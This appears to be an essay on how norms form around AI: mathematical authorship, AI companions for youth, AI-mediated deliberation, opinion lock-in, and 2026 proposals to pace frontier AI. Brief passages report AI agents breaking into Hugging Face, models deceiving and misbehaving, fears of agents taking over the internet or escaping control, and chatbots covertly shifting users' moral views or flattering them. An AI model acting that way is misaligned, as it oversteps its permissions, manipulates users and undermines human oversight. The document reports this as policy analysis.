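OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks a few scientific papers named it as an author. In January 2023 the journals *Nature* and *Science* ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position in February. That September the publisher of *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, said it would retract a paper whose authors had not disclosed their use of ChatGPT. The paper's text included "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button.

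Editors could quickly settle whether AI can be an author because they already expected authors to answer for their work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that can carry out research by themselves. It argues that such a system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the scientists who use it must supervise it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the result.

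Mathematicians had to reconsider the question when AI began to do more than help with the writing. A reasonable starting date is August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and some mathematicians began reporting that it helped with small open problems. The next month, about 60 people met in Leiden to discuss machines in mathematical research. The table counts this meeting as an objection, which is a stretch because it was a conference rather than a protest. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to give credit and responsibility only to humans. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

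The declaration's drafters wrote that it reflected AI and mathematical practice as of May 2026. In early October, OpenAI released about 700 mathematics papers written by AI. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). The declaration partly addresses this problem by calling for results to appear in peer-reviewed publications. But its drafters were thinking mainly of mathematicians who use AI, and a company can now release more papers at once than referees could check in months.

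Many mathematicians now disclose their use of AI, but this is not yet a settled norm. The mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics over five days in September 2026. He found that 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, eight used it only for tasks such as language editing, and six stated that they had not used it. The other 85 had no statement. If the statements are accurate, the share of papers that used AI for mathematics lies somewhere between

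53 / 152 ≈ 35%  and  (53 + 85) / 152 ≈ 91%

The range is so wide because a missing statement can mean either that the authors used no AI or that they used it and did not disclose it. If the norm were settled, readers could safely assume that the authors had used no AI. De Bie therefore asks people who have not used AI to say so too. He emailed every paper's authors and received 33 replies. Several promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the model they had used.

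Stricter rules may raise the share of papers with a statement, which was 44% in De Bie's sample. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require a statement with every new submission by the end of the year. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements.

Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, writes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that several mathematicians declined to sign it because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The declaration allows only humans to be authors. Harris defends this rule as a political statement and accepts that it does not follow from the concept of an author.

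Researchers also have no custom for what they owe someone who typed an idea into a chatbot, though they have one for ideas that colleagues share in conversation. This became an issue in biology after Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery by itself. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the doubts of a scientist in Copenhagen, who said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work.

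Mathematicians have resolved at least one dispute about AI quickly. In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Thousands of people signed a letter against it, partly because they expected the companies to take credit for the students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how two well-known professors brought organisers and critics together. By late September, the two sides had agreed to look for better proofs of known results instead, with other sponsors. It helped that they were arguing about a single event that had not happened yet, and that most of them belonged to the same profession.

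### AI companions for young people

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). An 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, asked different questions and similarly found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of those with a companion said they could open up to it more easily than to some people close to them (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

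Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that this does not show whether AI made them lonely, loneliness led them to AI, or something else explains both. A large difference can appear even if AI companions have no effect on anyone's loneliness. Suppose, for example, that 30 in every 100 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely use a companion but only a quarter of the others do. Then 32.5 in 100 use one, close to Gallup's figure. Among users, 46% (15 of 32.5) are lonely, compared with 22% (15 of 67.5) of non-users.

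The survey is more informative about whether chatbots have replaced friends. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used a companion, at least 26% of the young people had both, which is nearly four in five companion users. Companion users also seem fairly unimpressed by their AI friends. In most countries, they most often gave them a medium rating.

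Studies that follow people over time can give better evidence of cause. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes one in which researchers tracked more than 2,000 people for 12 months and concluded that talking to chatbots makes people lonelier. The researchers also recorded major events in people's lives, which rules out some other explanations, but participants still chose how much to use a chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, however, found in experiments published in 2025 that people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion. Both results could be true, since relieving loneliness in the moment may also make it easier for people to keep spending time alone.

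Regulators acted before this evidence was available. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority used general privacy law to order Replika to stop using Italians' personal data, partly because of risks to children. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and a year later the company announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

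New York's law on AI companions, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California followed in January 2026 with extra rules for children, including reminders to take a break. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

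In 2022, Character.AI's companions soon lost track of what a user had told them. By the time New York's law took effect in 2025, leading chatbots could speak aloud and remember earlier conversations. These abilities make it easier to become attached to a chatbot, and reminders that it is a machine may do little to prevent that.

### Old norms and missing concepts

Some of these norms may have formed sooner than others because the wrong was more familiar, but profit could also explain the difference. Companies earn money from young people who like their AI companions, whereas a journal loses little by refusing to list ChatGPT as an author. Comparing two questions about the same technology is a better test, because both involve mostly the same companies and interests.

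Legislators found it fairly easy to require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. People already had a norm against deceiving others about who they are dealing with, and California had applied it to some automated accounts in 2018. Disclosure does not help a parent whose 13-year-old already knows that her AI companion is a program and prefers it to her classmates.

Parents and lawmakers can borrow norms from older relationships, but those norms conflict. If the companion is like a therapist, it should keep most of what the girl tells it private. If it is more like a toy, her parents may reasonably expect to know everything it records. If it is like a friend, a company that designs it to keep her talking comes close to exploiting a friendship. No existing concept clearly fits, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what the company owes her.

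Mathematicians face a similar problem with authorship. They readily agree that a human must answer for errors in a published proof, but they disagree about credit. The person who found a proof used to be the person who answered for it, so nobody needed to say which role made someone an author. AI can now separate the two roles, much as ventilators made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working. Mathematicians may eventually need a separate word for each role.

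Even the norm on sexual images is incomplete. Nearly everyone condemns publishing a fake nude of a classmate, but it is harder to explain what is wrong with making one and never showing it to anybody. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman asked why most people think a private sexual fantasy about a real person is permissible but object to a private deepfake, when the two seem to differ very little. He answers that sexual deepfakes as a whole help keep women in an inferior position, even if a single hidden one harms nobody. Others would say that an image, unlike a thought, can leak. The Take It Down Act covers publishing such images and threatening to do so, while a British act of 2025 also makes it a crime in England and Wales to create one.

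In all three areas, people quickly extended an old norm and left a newer question open, which suggests that profit is not the whole explanation. But a few comparisons cannot show how long the newer questions will take to settle. Doctors took about fifteen years to agree on brain death, so four years of argument about AI companions is not unusually slow. If that argument also takes fifteen years, though, the children using companions now will have grown up before it ends.

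### Why concern is not yet a norm

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% of adults held this view, 2% thought AI was moving too slowly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 16% were unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71% said too fast and 2% said too slow.

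This view crosses party lines. In another YouGov poll at the end of that month, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

These results are unusually one-sided for a question about technology, but they do not amount to a norm against building AI quickly. A norm is a rule about what somebody should do. A person who thinks smoking in a restaurant is wrong can object when someone at the next table lights up, but a person who thinks AI is moving too fast has no similar occasion to object. She may not know whether her complaint is with the company that trained the newest model, the employer who bought it or the friend who uses it to write birthday messages, and she may well use it herself. *Americans and AI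 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of Americans using chatbots has grown even though opinion leans negative.

A norm also depends on what people expect of one another, but these polls measure only personal opinions. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that is anxious about AI and sees its expansion as almost inevitable. People who expect everyone else to carry on as before have little reason to be the first to change their own behavior.

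In the experiments by Centola and Andreoni and their colleagues, people who wanted a change had a specific alternative to adopt, either a new name or the colour green. More than 60% of Americans now share a worry about AI and can see from published polls that others share it, but they have no agreed alternative to switch to.

If enough people supported a more specific rule, such as one that barred companies from offering an AI companion to children until independent researchers had studied it for a year, anyone could check whether a company had complied and criticise it if it had not. Support might well be lower than 60%, because some people who dislike the pace of AI would think a year too long or want the companion for their own child.

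## Could AI speed up moral learning, or stall it?

Most Americans worry about the pace of AI, but they have not agreed on a rule for dealing with it. AI might help people find such rules sooner by showing them unfamiliar arguments and drafting statements they could all accept. It might also hold them back if they take their opinions from systems trained on existing opinions. In experiments, AI has helped small groups agree. The evidence that it narrows the range of opinion in whole populations is much weaker, although it can change what individuals think.

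### A machine for finding common ground

In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for example to older patients. Several rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and other experts produced a widely praised new formula with ten variables. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and point out that the process took 20 years.

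Several of them had already built a system to speed up such discussions. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK.

Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a private answer to a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each person's answer to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election with these predictions. It does this several times, and the group ranks the winning drafts. Members then criticise the group's favourite, and the system produces revised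 versions in the same way. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, they gave one member some training and offered a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements were shorter, which lowered their ratings. But participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

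The researchers also measured how united each group was before and after its discussions:

group agreement = difference between the % who agree and the % who disagree

This measure rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority raises it from 20 to 60, so an average gain of eight points is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not become more united, so the mediation seems to have mattered. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, because views also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

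Another 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. On five of the nine, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that begins with a false belief may agree on it.

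The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and its revised statements gave them 36%. But these weights are averages, so the minority may still have lost out in some discussions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion.

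### What later experiments found

Google DeepMind, which developed the Habermas Machine, has since tested other ways of using AI in group discussions. The results are more mixed than those of the original experiment, which none of these tests repeats.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three spend five minutes discussing how to divide money between charities, and their decisions affected $7,200 in real donations. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement compared with no facilitator. Participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make participation more equal. It also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Five minutes is very short, but people evidently can't judge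 an AI facilitator's influence by how fair it feels.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI before the discussion began. Their results cover 1,173 Americans who discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video.

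About 62% of the chatbot groups had a better discussion than the typical video group, judged by qualities such as giving reasons and showing respect. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. But the AI model that questioned the participants also scored their discussions, though the researchers checked a sample of messages by hand.

By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, roughly three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. The chatbot mainly affected when they changed their minds. Before the discussion started, 30% of those who had used it had changed their answer, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. The chatbot also made people more ready to talk.

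Some critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

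A further problem for moral learning is that agreement depends on who takes part. Five Liverpool merchants in 1787 could probably have agreed about the slave trade quickly. A better mediator would not have helped them much, because the people who could have told them what was wrong with the trade were not there.

### Which steps AI can hasten

The Habermas Machine helps with a fairly late step in forming a norm. It works from written opinions that people already hold, and its role ends before anyone has to live by the result.

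AI could also help people be heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their experiences of a policy, and a display that lets others explore the answers. In an experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the display saw the process as more legitimate and understood other people's perspectives better. Kitcher would welcome a tool like this, since he wants societies to look for complaints. Anderson would probably reply that people who profit from a practice can understand its victims well and still continue it.

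A third use is to show people what others already think. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favors AI that discovers agreement among people's own statements over AI that generates agreement for them. Accurate information about public opinion can correct false beliefs about what other people want. This fits the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, in which polls helped groups abandon a norm that most members no longer wanted.

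People still have to take part, though. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Even willing participants have limited time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) calls human attention the main bottleneck and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

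One small study gives reason to doubt that such representatives would reach the same conclusions as the people they stand for. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of using AI in hiring. At first, those who had looked for jobs held different views from those who had not, but most of the difference disappeared after they talked. When language models stood in for them, the two groups moved only about a third as far towards each other.

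A social norm depends on what people expect of one another. People who send an AI to a discussion in their place may keep the same expectations as before, even if the AI represents them perfectly, so the discussion may not change the norm.

### When models repeat what people already think

Companies train language models on what people have written and on which answers people prefer. If people then adopt opinions from the models, their later writing and preferences will carry those opinions into the next round of training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock a whole population into a false belief.

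In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering new but imperfect evidence. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and tells everyone the result. People give this result a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

The trouble is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They become more confident, the AI picks up their new confidence, and they hear it back again. Each trip round the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

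(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is below 1, the repetition fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and people become certain of something false. Over 50 trips around the loop, a value of 0.9 shrinks the recycled confidence to about 0.5% of its original size, while a value of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. With 100 people, the result exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1.

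Even with millions of users, a chatbot may need more than a little trust to mislead them all, because, as Qiu and his co-authors note, the weight given to each person usually falls as a group grows. If an AI with twice as many users gives each of them half as much weight, the danger stays the same. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users. It assumes that evidence gradually reveals a right answer, which may not be true of a moral question.

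They then simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a hundred AI agents with opinions on topics such as whether population decline would benefit the young. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was summarising their own views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. The researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how the loop could work but not how people would behave.

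The evidence about people comes from WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models on a free website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Messages count as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

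Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The sudden turns are the best evidence for the loop, because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But a new version has many changes besides more recent training data, and any of them could affect how people use it. Qiu and his co-authors are not yet certain what caused the drops and call for randomised experiments. The messages are also an imperfect measure of belief, since someone can ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without becoming more narrow-minded.

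### How AI changes people's views

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about half of the loop, the influence of AI on people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contested questions, some of them with a deliberately biased autocomplete tool. Those who used it shifted their attitudes towards the position the tool favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

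In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and other scenarios with a neutral one. The first chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them. The study is small, but the result is worrying because a company or government could give a popular chatbot similar instructions.

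Ordinary conversations seem to have less effect. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that they barely changed people's opinions, while the chatbot's position moved an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, generally towards the user's. A chatbot that shifts position this easily is unlikely to impose its views on users, but it also does little to challenge theirs.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models. The study compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people had heard balanced evidence and discussed the same proposals. The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. This supports the hopeful case that AI could speed up moral learning, since a conversation with a chatbot takes about ten minutes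 and a deliberative poll requires people to meet.

The polls had also brought people's views closer together, but after the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out. The increase was not clearly different from that among people who had only chatted about travel. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do. People showed no sign of all drifting towards one opinion. But all six models influenced them in much the same way, so a choice of companies may add less variety than one would expect.

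The case that AI has a homogenising effect may be stronger for language. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research from several fields and warn that AI could standardise how people write and reason. In a simulation of 100 writers, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that retraining a shared model on its users' writing reduced the variety of their language. Fully adapting the model to each writer left about three times as much variety as not adapting it.

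However, adapting chatbots to their users would do less for moral learning. It could preserve the differences between people while reinforcing the views they already hold. Vegetarians and farmers, for example, might disagree as much as before but have fewer chances to learn why.

### Value lock-in

People can recover from a narrowing of opinion if they can still change their minds later, but value lock-in would take that ability away. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that values often show "early plasticity, later rigidity", meaning that people can influence them at first but find them very hard to change afterwards.

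Advanced AI could make the rigid period far longer. In the past, even the most powerful rulers died, and younger people with different views replaced their supporters. An AI system that enforced a ruler's values would not age, and its owners could copy it exactly, so generational replacement would no longer have the same effect. Such a lock-in could be deliberate, whereas the loop that Qiu and his co-authors describe can arise without anyone intending it.

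Permanence can be good, and few people would object if the ban on slavery lasted for ever. The danger is that every society has probably been certain of some things that its descendants came to regard as terrible, and people today cannot reliably tell which of their own certainties might be judged the same way.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls MacAskill's claims about plasticity and rigidity contentious. It also objects that MacAskill and his movement have given themselves the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. This objection doesn't refute the warning about lock-in, but anyone who proposes to prevent lock-in has to explain who would be in charge.

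### The long reflection

MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have proposed a remedy called the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before making any irreversible choice, such as whether to settle other planets. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) quotes a definition under which this period would last "perhaps tens of thousands of years". In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places it after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophes. He does not expect everyone to spend it doing philosophy.

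The argument for waiting is that if civilisation could last for millions of years, a delay of ten thousand years would use up less than 1% of that time, while an irreversible mistake could spoil nearly all of it. The same reasoning applies to AI on a smaller scale, because a few years of delay would do little harm compared with making the wrong values permanent.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody could keep the world stable for so long without enormous power. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reports his argument that many small, correlated choices can add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. American suburbs grew in roughly this way, as one family after another bought a car. Stopping all such changes would require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. A body with that much power could easily lock in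 its own values, which is what the long reflection is supposed to prevent.

Stocker doubts that people could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harm to themselves or the environment. He also questions whether anyone can do moral philosophy well apart from the situations it is about. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could damage people's ability to reason and to make moral progress.

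The history of moral learning supports these last two objections. Doctors, for example, could not have settled the question of brain death before there were ventilators. But some moral questions, such as how to treat animals or what the rich owe the poor, don't depend on any new technology. People could make progress on those while leaving other choices open.

MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal that societies can only approximate. He suggests a "morally exploratory world", in which communities live by different rules and people can move between them. This answers much of the objection about practice, because people would learn by trying things. It doesn't fully answer Hanson, since someone would still have to stop any one community from taking over and protect people's right to leave. MacAskill accepts that preventing a worse lock-in may require locking in some rules of this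 kind.

### Faster argument and faster learning

The time it takes to settle a norm includes time spent arguing and time spent waiting for something to argue about. If AI makes only the arguing k times as fast, then

total time = time for experience + (time for argument / k)

Suppose a norm takes 15 years to form, ten for people to discover what a technology does to them and five for them to argue about it. If AI makes the argument ten times as fast, the total falls to 10.5 years. Even if the argument were instant, the norm would still take ten years. This would help, but not enough to keep up if technology sped up tenfold, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might.

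AI might help more with questions on which people already have the experience they need. Mathematicians know what it is like to work with AI, and their dispute about credit might end sooner if someone found wording that both sides could accept. AI might also sometimes shorten the wait for evidence. Companies hold records of millions of chatbot conversations, and an AI system could search them for early signs of harm if the companies allowed it and users' privacy could be protected.

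Faster argument can also leave a society with a worse norm if people settle a question before those with the most to lose understand what is happening to them. Parents could use AI to agree in one afternoon on whether ten-year-olds should have chatbots as friends, but they would have to wait about ten years to see what kind of adults those children became.

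## Which delays have been proposed for AI, and how would they work?

If AI can do little to shorten the wait for experience, people who want society to keep up can try to slow AI down. In 2023 an open letter asked the leading developers to stop training stronger models for six months, and none of them did. In 2026 the heads of several of those companies proposed delays. Their plans and their critics' plans would limit the computing power used for research, require evidence of safety before the next step, or cap how far AI can advance at a time.

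### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on AI developers to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. The pause might have changed little at OpenAI, since Sam Altman said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5.

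In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

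This argument works well for safety research but less well for moral learning. Teachers in 2023 were already receiving essays written by ChatGPT, and six months without much improvement in the models would have helped them. Amodei mentions public deliberation as a further benefit of slowing down, but his plan gives most of the work to developers and evaluators.

AI companies made several disclosures before the 2026 proposals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

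A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and there were more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI supported the effort and said that the world would need to slow AI at some point if progress became fast enough (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

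In September Amodei argued that this point had come. AI systems were increasingly building the next AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some agreements between companies would need government support, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product.

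The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to wait. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still help a later delay work, since an auditor who already has access to a company could also check whether it is waiting.

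On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, with an outline for legislation. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

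These people all say they want to "pace" AI, but they have different mechanisms in mind. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the mechanisms into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and thinks a lasting policy would combine them in sequence. He separates pacing from safety law because a government could slow AI without regulating its safety, or the reverse. Leicht expects politicians to want a slowdown soon. If nobody has prepared a careful method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

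### Limits on computing power

An AI developer uses the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to research better models, so a government could slow progress by limiting the share that goes to research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to check compliance. The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip hours, user, model and data. An independent auditor would verify the log, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, the limit cuts research from about two-thirds of a company's computing power to about 20%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

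In a summary posted the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of extremely fast progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They think a year is too short to solve the problem and would use it to set up something more durable.

A company could cheat by disguising an experiment as a customer's job, or by labeling a project "safety" when it also makes the model more capable. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not work against such cheating, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% for research could be using 21%.

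The limit would also weaken as researchers learned to get more out of each chip. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Cutting research from 66% of a company's chips to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its former research computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, the company would make up the loss in about 16 months. It would probably take longer, because the cap would also slow the search for efficiency gains.

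Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. The company plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these measures.

### Safety gates

A safety gate stops a company at a chosen point until it shows that going further is safe. The company would usually present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model will not do serious harm or escape human control.

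*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes several checks from Amodei's outline. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. If the government found the risk to the public unacceptable, it could block a model's training, internal use or public release. If it could block only the release, a company could keep using the model in its own research.

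Pacing AI development by safety cases requires someone who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects they would end up approving dangerous work. Vague standards would also let an auditor favour one company over another.

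A gate can also stop a company too late. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, while the company was still preparing its safety case. Westover adds that a promise to stop in the future is hard for rivals to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. Gates also give companies a reason to avoid releasing models or running tests in which a model might behave badly, so the public would see less of what AI can do.

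Lifland shares many of these doubts but still wants governments to have the power to block a model. He argues that governments' decisions will be disputed, but that the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### A wait between generations

A speed limit restricts how much progress developers can make in a given time. The main proposal in Amodei's second essay is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could later make the wait much longer.

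This targets recursive self-improvement. If developers needed the newest model before they could start work on the next one, then

time per generation = development time + waiting period

A wait of 75 days would have these effects:

| Development time | Generations per year without a wait | With a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.2 |
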